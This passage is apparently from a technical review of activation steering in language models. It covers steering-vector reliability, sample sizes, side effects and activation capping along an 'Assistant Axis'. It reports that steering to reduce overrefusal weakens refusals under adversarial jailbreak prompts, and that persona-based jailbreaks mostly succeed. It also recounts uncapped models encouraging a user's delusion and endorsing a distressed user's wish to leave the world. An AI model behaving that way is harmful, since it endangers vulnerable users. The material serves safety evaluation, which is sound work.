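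Suppose one behaviour gives the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1), and another gives (1, 3) and (1, −3). All four have the same length. Each behaviour's steering vector is the average of its two differences. The first is (3, 0), which has a cosine similarity of 0.95 to each difference. The second is (1, 0), which has a similarity of only 0.32 and summarises both differences poorly, because most of each difference cancels out. Real data had the same pattern. The individual differences were about twice as long as the steering vector for the most steerable datasets, and more than four times as long for the least steerable.

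The other property is how well the two groups of activations separate along the steering direction. Braun projects every activation onto the line through the two group averages and computes the discriminability index:

d′ = |mean of positive group − mean of negative group| / √((variance of positive group + variance of negative group) / 2)

If the two groups average 1 and −1 and each has a standard deviation of 0.5, d′ is 4, and with bell-shaped groups about 2% of activations fall on the wrong side of the midpoint. If the standard deviation is 2, d′ is 1 and about 31% do. Datasets with higher directional agreement or higher d′ had larger average effects and fewer questions that moved the wrong way. These are correlations from one model and multiple-choice questions, so they don't establish that poor separation causes steering to fail.

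Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, tested d′ on three newer models and used it to choose the layer. A full search over 22 layers and five strengths took 110 runs for each behaviour. Searching only the three layers with the highest d′ took 15 runs and achieved a median of 97% of the full search's improvement on multiple-choice questions. In free text, the median was 90% to 100%, depending on how they built the vectors. The shortcut sometimes did much worse than the full search, as for hallucination in Gemma-2-9B, where it reached 76% accuracy instead of 96%.

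Hundia and colleagues also tried to predict whether steering would succeed on a particular input from its activation's position on the line. This worked for multiple-choice datasets with high d′, but the results in free text were inconsistent. A developer can therefore use d′ to narrow the search for a layer, but can't rely on activation positions to identify replies where steering will fail.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) uses the logit lens to measure how strongly a steering direction promotes the target token. In five models, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with how well different concepts could be steered. The measure is hard to apply to a behaviour such as sycophancy, which has no single target token.

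### Retesting on other models

Many steering papers report results on only a few models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) retested three published methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters.

DoLa is meant to make a model's answers more factual. It uses the logit lens to compare each token's probability at an earlier layer and at the last layer, and favours the tokens whose probability rises most. Its inventors had tested it only on the first Llama family. Da Silva and colleagues tested it on ten models using TruthfulQA. Accuracy rose from 26% to 32% on the first Llama and from 23% to 26% on Pythia. It did not change on five models and fell on three, including a drop from 44% to 39% on the largest Qwen 2.

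Part of DoLa's originally reported gain came from a scoring error. On one TruthfulQA measure, the first Llama scored 0.41 without DoLa. Its reported score with DoLa was 0.64, later corrected to 0.52.

DoLa assumes that factual knowledge builds up gradually from layer to layer. Da Silva and colleagues found that the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers both stayed low and then jumped at the same layer. Comparing the last layer with an early one therefore gives little information about which answer is correct.

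The other two methods are meant to replace worked examples in a prompt. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads on prompts with examples, and researchers add it to the residual stream. A task vector is a whole activation from such a prompt, and researchers substitute it for the activation in a prompt without examples. Da Silva and colleagues used 11 tasks, such as giving antonyms, naming capitals and translating words. The table gives the share of model-task combinations in which each method exceeded a given fraction of the model's accuracy with five examples in its prompt.

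| Method | 50% of that accuracy | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, after a wide search | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

These figures are generous because they use the best score from any setting, not the score from a setting chosen on separate data. Even so, function vectors recovered less than half of the accuracy in about a quarter of combinations.

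Function vectors rest on the assumption that a few heads carry the information about a task. That assumption held for some tasks and models. But when a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model was tested on naming capitals, the vector had little effect until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, half of all the heads in the model. The best layer also varied widely, and in some models no layer worked. Da Silva and colleagues compared the models' architectures and found no pattern that explained the failures.

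None of the three methods is a difference in means, so the results don't show that ordinary steering vectors transfer equally badly. The evidence on ordinary vectors is more limited but somewhat more favorable. Tan and colleagues found that steering tended to work well on the same datasets in Llama and Qwen, with a rank correlation of 0.77. When Raj set a moderate limit on lost ability, the 95% interval for the gain on test questions was entirely above zero in 48 of 55 settings. But both studies used multiple-choice questions and models with at most 14 billion parameters, and Raj built and tuned new vectors for each model. A developer with a much larger model would have to run the tests again.

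### How many prompts are enough

Suppose a model refuses 60% of 100 harmful requests without steering, and 72% of a separate set of 100 with it. The 95% margin of error on the difference is

1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40/100 + 0.72 × 0.28/100) ≈ 0.13

The true rise could plausibly be between about −1 and 25 points, so the test can't rule out that steering has no effect. With 1,000 requests in each set, this range narrows to about 8 to 16 points.

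Testing the same requests with and without steering often gives a narrower interval, and it lets researchers count the replies that got worse. If s is the share of requests on which the outcome changed, d is the net rise and n is the number of requests, the margin is 1.96 × √((s − d²)/n). Here are two possible results for 100 requests, both with a rise from 60% to 72%.

| Newly refused | Newly answered | Net rise | 95% interval |
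|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 | 12 points | 4 to 20 points |
| 26 | 14 | 12 points | 0 to 24 points |

In the second case, the model now helps with 14 of the 60 harmful requests it used to refuse, which the average does not show. If the model samples its replies at random, some outcomes would change even without steering, so researchers should also run the unsteered model twice and count the changes between the runs.

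Rewording requests adds less information than collecting new ones. If a team writes ten versions of each of 100 requests and the model responds the same way to all ten, the team has 1,000 results but only 100 independent ones. The team should then compute the confidence interval by resampling whole groups of related prompts, as Gao and colleagues did.

### What a reviewer should see

The invented example below shows what a useful report on a refusal vector might look like. In it, researchers tested 1,000 harmful requests with and without steering.

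| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Average rise in refusals | 12 points (95% interval 9 to 15) |
| Rise by type of request | From −3 points for fraud to 25 for weapons |
| Newly answered requests | 4%, compared with 1% between two unsteered runs |
| Five vectors from different random samples of training prompts | Rises of 9 to 13 points |
| Five rewordings of every request | Rises of 5 to 14 points |
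| The same method on three other models | Changes of 11, 2 and −1 points |

The breakdown suggests that a developer worried about fraud should not use this vector, although the average alone would make it look dependable. The results on other models would not support a claim about language models in general. If users are trying to get around the safeguard, the lowest figure for rewordings matters more than the average, because they can keep rewording a request until one version works.

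The random choice of training prompts affects a vector most when researchers have few examples. Braun found that vectors built from 5 to 30 pairs varied widely from one sample to the next. With 150 pairs, most had a cosine similarity above 0.95 to a vector built from 500. Teams that use only a few prompts should repeat the procedure with different prompts and report every result.

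## Checking what else the intervention changes

A steering vector that reliably increases refusals may also make the model worse at arithmetic or more likely to refuse harmless requests. Researchers can't test every behaviour, and their choice of which ones to measure can determine whether the method looks safe.

### Three kinds of specificity

*Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) divides specificity into three kinds. General specificity means the model stays fluent and keeps its skills at unrelated tasks. Control specificity means it keeps closely related behaviour that should not change. Robust specificity means that this related behaviour also stays the same under a distribution shift.

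Their main example is overrefusal, in which a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. Suppose a developer steers a model towards answering such requests. General specificity requires that the model still write fluently and solve arithmetic problems. Control specificity requires that it still refuse harmful requests. Robust specificity requires that it refuse them even in adversarial prompts, such as jailbreaks.

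Robust specificity differs from generalisation of the intended effect. Testing the vector on unfamiliar harmless requests shows whether it still reduces overrefusal, but not how it affects the model's responses to harmful requests in unfamiliar forms. Goyal and Daumé reviewed 12 earlier steering methods and benchmarks. Eight included a test of fluency or general performance, two included at least a partial test of related behaviour, and none tested that behaviour under distribution shift.

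### Differences and ratios

Goyal and Daumé measure specificity as a difference:

Δ = m(steered model) − m(unsteered model)

where m is any score for which higher is better, such as accuracy or the share of harmful requests refused. A large negative Δ means that steering did damage. Barez and colleagues propose a ratio instead:

specificity = |effect on the target| / (sum of |effects| on the target and all control behaviours)

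An intervention's specificity is the change in the target behaviour divided by the total change across the target and control behaviours. A value of 1 means that only the target changed. If an intervention changes the target by 0.30 and three control behaviours by 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05, its specificity is 0.30/0.50 = 0.6.

The ratio suits a claim about mechanism, such as that a component affects mainly refusal. It is less useful to a product team because it ignores the size of the damage. An intervention that changes the target by 0.04 and one control behaviour by 0.01 scores 0.8, and so does one that changes them by 0.40 and 0.10, although the second may do ten times as much harm. The ratio also counts an improvement in a control behaviour as a side effect and depends heavily on which control behaviours the researchers include. A reviewer should ask for the change in each behaviour even when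 a paper reports the ratio.

### Reducing overrefusal

Goyal and Daumé tested five ways of reducing overrefusal on four instruction-following models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, each with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Four of the methods also appeared in AxBench: the difference in means, the linear probe, the supervised steering vector and ReFT-r1.

Partial orthogonalisation starts from two vectors. One separates harmless requests that sound dangerous from ordinary harmless requests, and the other separates harmful requests from harmless ones. The method subtracts some or all of the first vector's component along the second, then removes the resulting direction from the model's activations. If the first vector is (2, 3) and the second is (1, 0), full subtraction leaves (0, 3). Removing that direction changes only the second coordinate, so the first, which distinguishes harmful requests,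 is unchanged.

Each method used 256 training and 100 validation examples and edited one layer at one token position. Goyal and Daumé tried several edit strengths and picked the one with the largest gap between compliance with harmless and harmful requests. They also added harmful requests paired with refusals to the training examples, to make the vectors less likely to weaken proper refusals. Most tests used 500 queries. The adversarial test paired each of 25 adversarial prompts with each of 100 harmful requests, for 2,500 cases.

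The next table gives the changes on Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over three runs. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K is a set of multi-step arithmetic word problems. Safety is one minus the harm score from Llama Guard 2, a model trained to detect harmful text.

| Method | Compliance with harmless requests | MMLU | GSM8K | Safety, ordinary harmful requests | Safety, adversarial prompts |
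|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered score | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.97 | 0.55 |
| Difference in means | +0.08 | −0.07 | +0.05 | −0.04 | −0.28 |
| Linear probe | +0.10 | 0.00 | +0.02 | −0.10 | −0.30 |
| Supervised steering vector | +0.04 | −0.08 | +0.03 | +0.01 | −0.19 |
| ReFT-r1 | +0.05 | +0.03 | +0.06 | −0.03 | −0.23 |
| Partial orthogonalisation | +0.09 | −0.01 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.25 |

A paper that left out the last column could present the difference in means as a success. Compliance with harmless requests rose from 0.84 to 0.92, and the small fall in safety on ordinary harmful requests was not statistically significant. But safety under adversarial prompts fell from 0.55 to 0.27. Including the adversarial result lowers the ratio measure from 0.08/(0.08 + 0.04) = 0.67 to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.04 + 0.28) = 0.20.

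Safety under adversarial prompts fell in all 20 combinations of method and model, by between 0.05 and 0.30. The table shows absolute falls of 0.19 to 0.30 on Llama-3.1-8B, which Goyal and Daumé describe as 35% to 55% because they measure them relative to the original 0.55. Leaving the extra refusals out of the training examples had little effect. Without them, the difference-in-means method raised compliance by 0.09 and lowered ordinary safety by 0.03 and adversarial safety by 0.28.

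Some methods lost less adversarial safety for the compliance they gained, though no method was best on every model. On Llama-3.2-3B, partial orthogonalisation raised compliance by 0.28 and lowered adversarial safety by 0.09, while the difference in means raised compliance by 0.32 and lowered adversarial safety by 0.15.

Goyal and Daumé looked for an explanation in the activations. They plotted the two main directions of variation and found that harmful requests in adversarial prompts lay much closer to harmless requests than ordinary harmful requests did. To see why this matters, suppose the model refuses whenever an internal score is above 10. An ordinary harmful request scores 18, the prop-knife question scores 12, and a harmful request in an adversarial prompt scores 11. Steering lowers every score by 3. The model now answers the prop-knife question, as intended, and still refuses the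 ordinary harmful request, which scores 15. But it also answers the adversarial request, which scores 8. Ordinary harmful requests are therefore a weak test of whether steering weakens refusal of harmful requests, because they start so far above the threshold.

The plot fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. The study also has no prompting baseline, and a system prompt that tells the model to be less cautious might weaken its defences just as much. The 2,500 adversarial cases come from only 25 prompts, so they provide less evidence than 2,500 unrelated cases would. Developers could tune a vector on adversarial prompts to reduce the loss, but Goyal and Daumé warn that the improvement may not carry over to new attacks.

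Whether the trade is acceptable again depends on how common each kind of request is. Suppose 500 of every 10,000 requests are harmless but sound dangerous, and 10 are harmful requests in adversarial prompts. If we treat the safety score as the share of safe replies and ignore ordinary harmful requests, the difference in means would produce 500 × 0.08 = 40 more useful answers and 10 × 0.28 = 2.8 more harmful ones. If a harmful answer is again 20 times as bad as a mistaken refusal, the added harm equals 56 mistaken refusals, which outweighs the 40 useful answers gained. Attackers can also try repeatedly, so the developer shouldn't count on adversarial requests staying rare.

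### Following a supplied text

Many products give a model documents or search results to answer from, but the model sometimes answers from what it learned in training instead. In their second case, Goyal and Daumé steered the same four models towards following a supplied text when it contradicts what the models learned in training. The control behaviour was answering from training when no text is supplied. To test robust specificity, they supplied a text on the right topic that did not contain the answer.

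In one example, the question is who won the 1994 American college basketball championship, and the original answer is Arkansas. The contradicting text names Duke, so a faithful model should answer "Duke". The distracting text reports Kentucky's win in 1996, so the model should still answer "Arkansas". The table shows the share of correct answers before and after steering with the difference in means.

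| Model | Contradicting text | No text | Distracting text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.35 → 0.52 | 0.49 → 0.48 | 0.46 → 0.25 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.55 → 0.80 | 0.42 → 0.40 | 0.25 → 0.04 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.52 → 0.62 | 0.32 → 0.27 | 0.22 → 0.04 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.55 → 0.69 | 0.18 → 0.20 | 0.14 → 0.01 |

The control test again showed little damage. But accuracy with a distracting text fell by 0.10 to 0.25 in all 20 combinations of method and model. The vectors seem to have made the models rely on any text they received, even when it didn't answer the question.

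This failure may matter more in everyday use than the first one, because search systems often return irrelevant passages. On Llama-3.1-8B, steering raised the score by 0.17 with contradicting texts and lowered it by 0.21 with distracting ones. Steering would therefore produce more correct answers overall only if contradicting texts outnumbered distracting ones by more than about five to four.

### Why the evidence on lost skills conflicts

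General skills held up fairly well in both cases. In the overrefusal study, Goyal and Daumé found a significant loss only for the supervised steering vector on Qwen, where the MMLU score fell from 0.62 to 0.33. They report that the fall of 0.07 for the difference in means on Llama-3.1-8B was not significant, but that doesn't rule out a real loss of that size, which would matter to a product team.

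In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) found far greater damage. They trained vectors to make three models mention AxBench concepts, then tested the models on shortened versions of GSM8K (arithmetic) and MMLU (knowledge). One type of vector acted on every token of the prompt and the reply, and the other on only four tokens of the prompt. Each cell in the next table gives the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, then on MMLU.

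| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 79.0 / 54.0 | 93.0 / 74.0 | 97.0 / 74.0 |
| Prompt asking for the concept | 61.0 / 53.7 | 88.6 / 62.1 | 93.4 / 63.8 |
| Vector on every token | 10.7 / 41.5 | 8.6 / 54.2 | 6.6 / 41.1 |
| Vector on four prompt tokens | 50.5 / 52.9 | 68.4 / 55.4 | 78.2 / 58.4 |

With a different training objective, steering every token left arithmetic accuracy at only 4% to 7%.

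Part of the conflict comes from the vectors' different purposes. A model may do worse at arithmetic when it has to work an unrelated concept into its solution, however it receives the instruction. Even giving the instruction in a prompt lowered the smallest model's arithmetic score by 18 points, though it lowered the largest model's by less than 4. Reducing overrefusal doesn't require a model to add an unrelated concept when it solves a word problem.

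The token positions probably explain much more. Goyal and Daumé edited a single position, chosen from the last five, because they expected that to disturb other behaviour the least. When Bao and colleagues steered every token, they changed the activations behind each step of the written solution, and later steps built on the altered steps. Limiting the edit to four prompt tokens recovered 40 to 72 points of arithmetic accuracy, depending on the model.

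On the two Gemma models, some of this recovery may reflect weaker steering. Bao and colleagues also used AxBench's 0 to 2 scale to score how well the replies to the arithmetic problems combined the concept with relevance and fluency. The four-token vectors scored 0.36 and 0.49 on the Gemma models, compared with 0.66 and 0.64 for vectors applied to every token. On Qwen, the four-token vector scored higher, at 1.04 against 0.75, and did far less damage. Prompting beat both types of vector on this score and on accuracy for every model.

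Strength matters too, but the two studies' settings are hard to compare because their vectors differ in length. Bao and colleagues reduced the every-token vectors to 80% and 50% of their trained strength, but this did not remove the trade-off between preserving the model's skills and keeping the concept in its replies when the model was prompted to omit it.

The measured damage also depends on the type of test. Steering every token lowered scores by 12 to 33 points on knowledge and 68 to 90 on arithmetic. An MMLU question requires one choice among four options, so guessing gets about 25%. In a long solution, one mistake can make the final answer wrong. Suppose a problem takes five steps and steering lowers the chance of getting each one right from 98% to 60%. Accuracy then falls from 0.98⁵, or about 90%, to 0.60⁵, or about 8%. Arithmetic can't fully explain the damage, though, because Goyal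 and Daumé also used GSM8K and found little loss.

A claim that steering preserves a model's skills therefore holds only for the positions, strengths and tasks tested. The settings Raj chose to protect a set of benchmarks could still harm the same model's skills outside that set. Researchers who use a benchmark to tune an intervention need different benchmarks to check it.

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* found a similar pattern in a broader comparison of 23 methods, using 15 measures on two Gemma models. As intervention strength increased, side effects generally grew along with the intended effect. No activation steering method made the model express the target concept more strongly than prompting did without also causing more side effects overall. When the prompts were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish instead of English, the intended effect often persisted, but replies became less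 fluent and less relevant. General specificity can therefore also fail under distribution shift, a case that Goyal and Daumé's three categories don't cover.

### Spillover between behaviours

Standard benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning can also miss changes in how a model treats its users. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *STEERINGSAFETY*, a benchmark originally called SteeringControl, measured such changes with 17 datasets. They steered three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, using five methods, to change harmfulness, hallucination or bias. They then measured everything they had not tried to change, and summarised it as

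entanglement = √(average of (steered score − unsteered score)²)

where the average covers all datasets outside the target category. Squaring stops gains and losses from cancelling out. If steering changes one score by 0.10 and leaves three others alone, entanglement is √(0.01/4) = 0.05. It is also 0.05 if all four scores change by 0.05. The measure therefore gives the overall size of the side effects but can hide a large change in one behaviour.

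Social behaviours, such as sycophancy and needlessly prolonging a conversation, changed most, along with moral and political judgements. Average entanglement in the worst-affected category exceeded 10% on Llama-3.1-8B and was around 5% on the other two models. Average entanglement for reasoning stayed below 2%. This is consistent with the collapse in arithmetic, because the reasoning tests were multiple-choice and did not depend on a long written solution.

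The direction of a side effect was often hard to predict. Steering against hallucination moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. Making a model less likely to refuse harmful requests did not always make it more biased, and reducing one form of bias sometimes increased another. Two methods with the same target could also have different side effects on the same model.

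Siu and colleagues normally discarded steering directions that greatly changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions. Without this filter, entanglement increased in most cases and often more than doubled. They also tried conditional steering, which reads the activations first and edits them only when the input resembles the target cases. This generally gave a better balance between intended and unintended effects, but it worked poorly for bias. The bias questions probably resembled the ordinary instructions used to set the condition, so the edit switched on too often. Conditional steering also had severe side effects in one case, when using it against hallucination on Llama made the model more biased and more willing to answer harmful requests.

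In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) scored 67 behaviours in three models while steering each behaviour for which they had a working vector. Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs of steered and scored behaviours showed a significant side effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The median significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, while random vectors changed scores by about 0.007. Steering's tendency to make replies either more elaborate or more terse, whatever its purpose, accounted for about 64% of the variation.

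The side effects of steering were often asymmetric. On one Gemma model, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The cosine similarity between two vectors can't predict this asymmetry, because it is the same in both directions. Similarity measures explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects.

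The evidence is mixed on whether similarity can at least warn of damage to refusals. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, found that similarity strongly predicted changes in safety in five of six models, even for traits with no obvious link to refusal. Ong and colleagues, however, found no positive correlation between similarity and changes in refusal. It is safest to measure refusals directly after steering, even when the vector looks unrelated to refusal.

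Ong and colleagues also built a method that forecasts side effects using only the unsteered model. It correctly predicted whether the behaviour would increase or decrease for 68% to 78% of the major side effects it flagged. The forecasts could help a team decide which tests to run first, but they are wrong too often to replace the tests.

### Choosing tests close to the target

In both of Goyal and Daumé's cases, the damage appeared where the model should have done the opposite of what the vector encouraged. The model did worse on requests it should refuse when steered to answer more requests, and on texts it should ignore when steered to trust supplied texts. The easy versions of these tests missed most of the damage. The practical rule is to start with inputs that call for the opposite response, then test harder versions of them. After that, a team can add tests of behaviours that steering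 often disturbs, such as response length and sycophancy, and of at least one skill that requires long written answers.

The table applies this rule, with illustrative limits, to the refusal vector from the restated claim. The vector is meant to raise refusals of harmful requests from 80% to at least 90%.

| Test | What it checks | Limit chosen in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harmless requests | Control specificity | At most 1 point more refusals |
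| Harmless requests that sound dangerous | Control specificity | At most 3 points more refusals |
| The same harmless requests in other languages and late in long conversations | Robust specificity | At most 3 points more refusals in each group |
| Multi-step arithmetic and coding, with full written answers | General specificity | At most 1 point less accuracy |
| Fluency, relevance and length of everyday replies | General specificity | No drop in ratings larger than 0.05 out of 2, and at most 10% change in length |
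| Agreement with users' false statements, and openness about uncertainty | Spillover | At most 2 points worse |
| Harmful requests in adversarial prompts | Whether the intended effect generalises | No fall in refusals |

For a vector that reduces refusals, ordinary harmful requests would become the control test, and adversarial prompts would become the test of robust specificity.

Each test needs enough examples to detect a loss as large as the limit set for that test. If the vector changes the outcome on 2% of harmless requests, equally often in each direction, the team needs about 770 requests to rule out a rise of more than one percentage point. With 100 requests, the margin of error would be nearly three percentage points.

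The team should also run the suite on the model with a system prompt that achieves the same refusal rate as the intervention. Comparing the two at different refusal rates would favour whichever method changed the model less.

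## Steering in long conversations: the case of activation capping

Most of the tests described so far score a single reply. But conversations with an assistant often run for dozens of turns, and both the model's behaviour and the effect of steering can change along the way. Activation capping is meant to keep a model's character stable over such conversations. It came out of the exploratory project on the assistant persona, and *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes every step from the finding to the intervention.

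### Finding the Assistant Axis

Developers train a chat model to play one helpful character, the Assistant, but the model can play many others. To find out how models represent the difference between the Assistant and other characters, Lu and colleagues listed 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, and used five system prompts for each. Three openly available models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, so each model gave 1,200 answers per role. The researchers discarded answers that did not express the role and averaged the activations over the rest to get role vectors.

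The models also answered the questions as themselves. The Assistant Axis is a difference in means, computed separately at each layer:

v = (mean activation as the Assistant) − (mean of the role vectors)

The axis could have been an artifact of this contrast, so Lu and colleagues also looked for the main direction of variation among the role vectors alone. That direction had evaluators and consultants at one end and ghosts and bards at the other. The cosine similarity between this direction and the Assistant Axis was above 0.71 at each model's middle layer.

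Steering provided the causal evidence. When Lu and colleagues pushed Qwen away from the Assistant and told it to act as an economist, it claimed to come from São Paulo. They also tried 1,100 persona-based jailbreaks, in which the user asks the model to play a character who would help with something harmful. Steering towards the Assistant significantly reduced harmful replies, mostly because the models discussed a harmless version of the subject, not because they refused. A language model labelled the replies for harmfulness, and its labels matched a person's on 91.6% of 200 replies.

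### Measuring persona drift

In persona drift, a model slips out of its usual character and starts behaving in harmful or bizarre ways. To measure it, Lu and colleagues had other language models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. They ran 100 conversations on each of four subjects: coding, writing, emotional problems and the nature of AI. For each turn, they averaged the tested model's activations over its reply and projected the result onto the axis.

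The models stayed near the Assistant end when they helped with code or writing. They moved well away from it in conversations about emotional problems or AI, whichever model played the user.

Where a reply falls on the axis appears to depend mainly on the user's latest message, although the word "drift" suggests that something builds up inside the model. The content of that message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. In one conversation, Qwen was playing a broker of illegal financial tips, and a series of ordinary how-to questions brought it back to the Assistant range.

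Lu and colleagues also tested whether distance from the Assistant predicts harmful replies. They paired 2,750 opening turns, most of which gave the model an unusual role, with 440 harmful questions. The correlation between the model's position after the opening turn and its rate of harmful replies was 0.39 to 0.52, so position explained roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. The model was about equally far from the Assistant when playing angels and demons, but it gave more harmful replies as a demon.

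Fifteen turns is short for some uses. *ContextEcho* (2026) used models' behaviour to measure drift in long sessions where they worked as coding agents. It found drift across 23 frontier models from 10 organisations, although some drifted much more than others. Compacting the conversation history did not reliably reset the persona. The stability Lu and colleagues found in coding conversations may therefore not extend to long agent sessions.

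### The capping rule

Activation capping sets a minimum for the activation's projection onto the axis. If v has length 1 and τ is the threshold, the rule is

h′ = h + max(0, τ − h·v) v

Suppose v = (0.6, 0.8), τ = 5 and the activation is h = (2, 1). The projection is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, which is 3 below the threshold. The rule therefore adds 3v = (1.8, 2.4). The new activation is (3.8, 3.4), and its projection is exactly 5. An activation of (5, 5) has a projection of 7, so the rule does not change it.

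The name "activation capping" is confusing because a cap usually limits something from above. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) calls this operation a "floor", which is clearer, and reserves "cap" for removing whatever exceeds a threshold.

Capping is a form of conditional steering. In some conditional methods, the prompt determines once whether steering is applied to the whole reply, whereas in capping this is set at every token, and the size of the edit depends on how far the activation has fallen.

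### Choosing the layers and the threshold

Capping a single layer had little useful effect, perhaps because later layers can undo the correction. Lu and colleagues tried capping blocks of neighbouring layers at different depths and settled on 8 of Qwen's 64 layers (46 to 53) and 16 of Llama's 80 (56 to 71).

To choose the threshold, the researchers took the projections of the answers used to map the roles and tested their 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. The 25th percentile gave the best balance between reducing harmful replies and preserving skills. It was also close to the average projection of the Assistant's own replies.

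If the capping threshold is near the Assistant's average activation and ordinary values spread evenly around that average, about half of them fall below the threshold. Capping would then edit many ordinary tokens, though usually by a small amount. Anthropic, however, describes capping as a light-touch method that intervenes only when activations leave their normal range. A reviewer should ask what share of tokens capping edits in everyday conversations and how large the edits are.

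### Fewer harmful replies

With these settings, capping reduced harmful replies to the persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60%, according to Lu and colleagues, or roughly 50%, according to Anthropic's summary. Both figures are relative. Without steering, the jailbreaks succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model, so a 60% reduction would leave a success rate of about 26% to 35%. That is still well above the rate of harmful replies when Lu and colleagues asked the harmful questions without a jailbreak, which was at most 4.5%.

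They tested skills on four benchmarks: IFEval for following instructions (541 problems), MMLU Pro for knowledge (1,400), GSM8K for arithmetic (1,000) and EQ-Bench for emotional intelligence (171). They found no overall loss, and some scores rose slightly. The arithmetic result is encouraging because capping applies to every token, and the vectors that Bao and colleagues applied to every token ruined long written solutions.

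Lu and colleagues chose the settings by adding up the changes on the four benchmarks, so a gain on one could offset a loss on another. They also appear to have reported their results on the same benchmarks, which tends to make the chosen settings look better than they are. Small losses would be hard to detect anyway, because the score of a model that answers 70% of 1,400 questions correctly has a 95% margin of error of about 2.4 percentage points.

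The evidence on capping in long conversations comes from a few case studies, not from these figures. Lu and colleagues replayed troubling conversations with capping switched on. In one, a simulated user became convinced that Qwen was waking up and said that relatives were worried. The uncapped model encouraged the belief, while the capped model hedged and nudged the user towards healthier behaviour. In another, Llama had endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. The capped version recognised the distress and suggested contact with other people.

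Capping was designed for these situations, and the improvements are large. But the researchers picked the conversations because the uncapped model had behaved badly, so a second uncapped run might have gone better too. They also replayed the user's original messages word for word, although a real user would have responded to the new replies.

### Does editing less cost less?

Capping should do less damage than a constant steering vector, because it leaves some activations alone and changes others only slightly. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski et al., 2026) tests this idea with two rules. Both leave an activation alone if its projection is above a threshold. Below the threshold, one rule moves the projection to a fixed target, and the other reflects it across the threshold. The table shows the resulting projections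 for a threshold of 5.

| Original projection | Constant steering (adds 3) | Capping | Move to a target of 9 | Reflect across 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 8 |
| 4.9 | 7.9 | 5 | 9 | 5.1 |
| 7 | 10 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The rules differ most just below the threshold. Capping and reflection barely change an activation of 4.9, while the target rule changes it a lot.

Herbster and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B system prompts that told it to hide its mistakes or be dismissive of upset users. They then steered it back towards honesty or compassion. Scores for the trait and coherence run from 0 to 100. Without steering, the model's accuracy on MMLU was 82.2%.

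| Method | Honesty | Coherence | MMLU change | Compassion | Coherence | MMLU change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad system prompt, no steering | 24 | 94 | – | 25 | 88 | – |
| Constant steering | 75 | 89 | −13 | 78 | 87 | −7 |
| Move to target | 77 | 87 | −16 | 75 | 91 | −4 |
| Reflect | 62 | 89 | −3 | 71 | 95 | 0 |

When models were steered towards honesty, the target rule reduced their knowledge more than constant steering did, even though the rule edits selectively. Herbster and colleagues traced this to ordinary text, such as exam questions, whose activations fell near or below the honesty threshold. The rule treated these activations as dishonest and pushed them all the way to the target. Reflection preserved knowledge much better, but it also restored less honesty, so part of its advantage may come from weaker steering.

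This evidence about capping is indirect, because Herbster and colleagues used other directions and did not test Lu and colleagues' rule. It suggests that capping does little damage mainly because its edits shrink to zero near the threshold. The threshold is so close to the Assistant's average that a rule that made large edits could do a lot of damage.

Selective rules also degraded replies less over several turns. Herbster and colleagues ran 40 ten-turn conversations with a simulated user in distress. Under constant steering, coherence declined, and the share of repeated four-word sequences within a reply rose from about 4% to 18%. With reflection, repetition stayed stable.

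Engineers can also edit less by stopping the steering early. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) tested short interventions on four models and five tasks. Steering only one or a few tokens often had a similar effect on behaviour to steering throughout, while preserving more of the models' general ability.

### What the cache carries forward

Repetition under constant steering may come partly from the way models store a conversation. For every token, each attention layer computes a key, which helps determine how much later tokens attend to it, and a value, which is the information they receive. The model keeps these in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation for each new token. Steering a token at layer 20 also changes its keys and values from layer 21 onwards, and the altered versions stay in the cache.

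A later token is then steered twice, once by the vector and once through the steered tokens it attends to. Suppose the vector shifts each generated token by 1, and the next attention layer adds half the average shift of the tokens it attends to. Early in a conversation, when 10% of the attention goes to steered tokens, the total shift is 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 1.05. Later, when 90% does, it is 1.45. Each further layer can add more, so a steering strength that works in the first reply may be too high by the twentieth.

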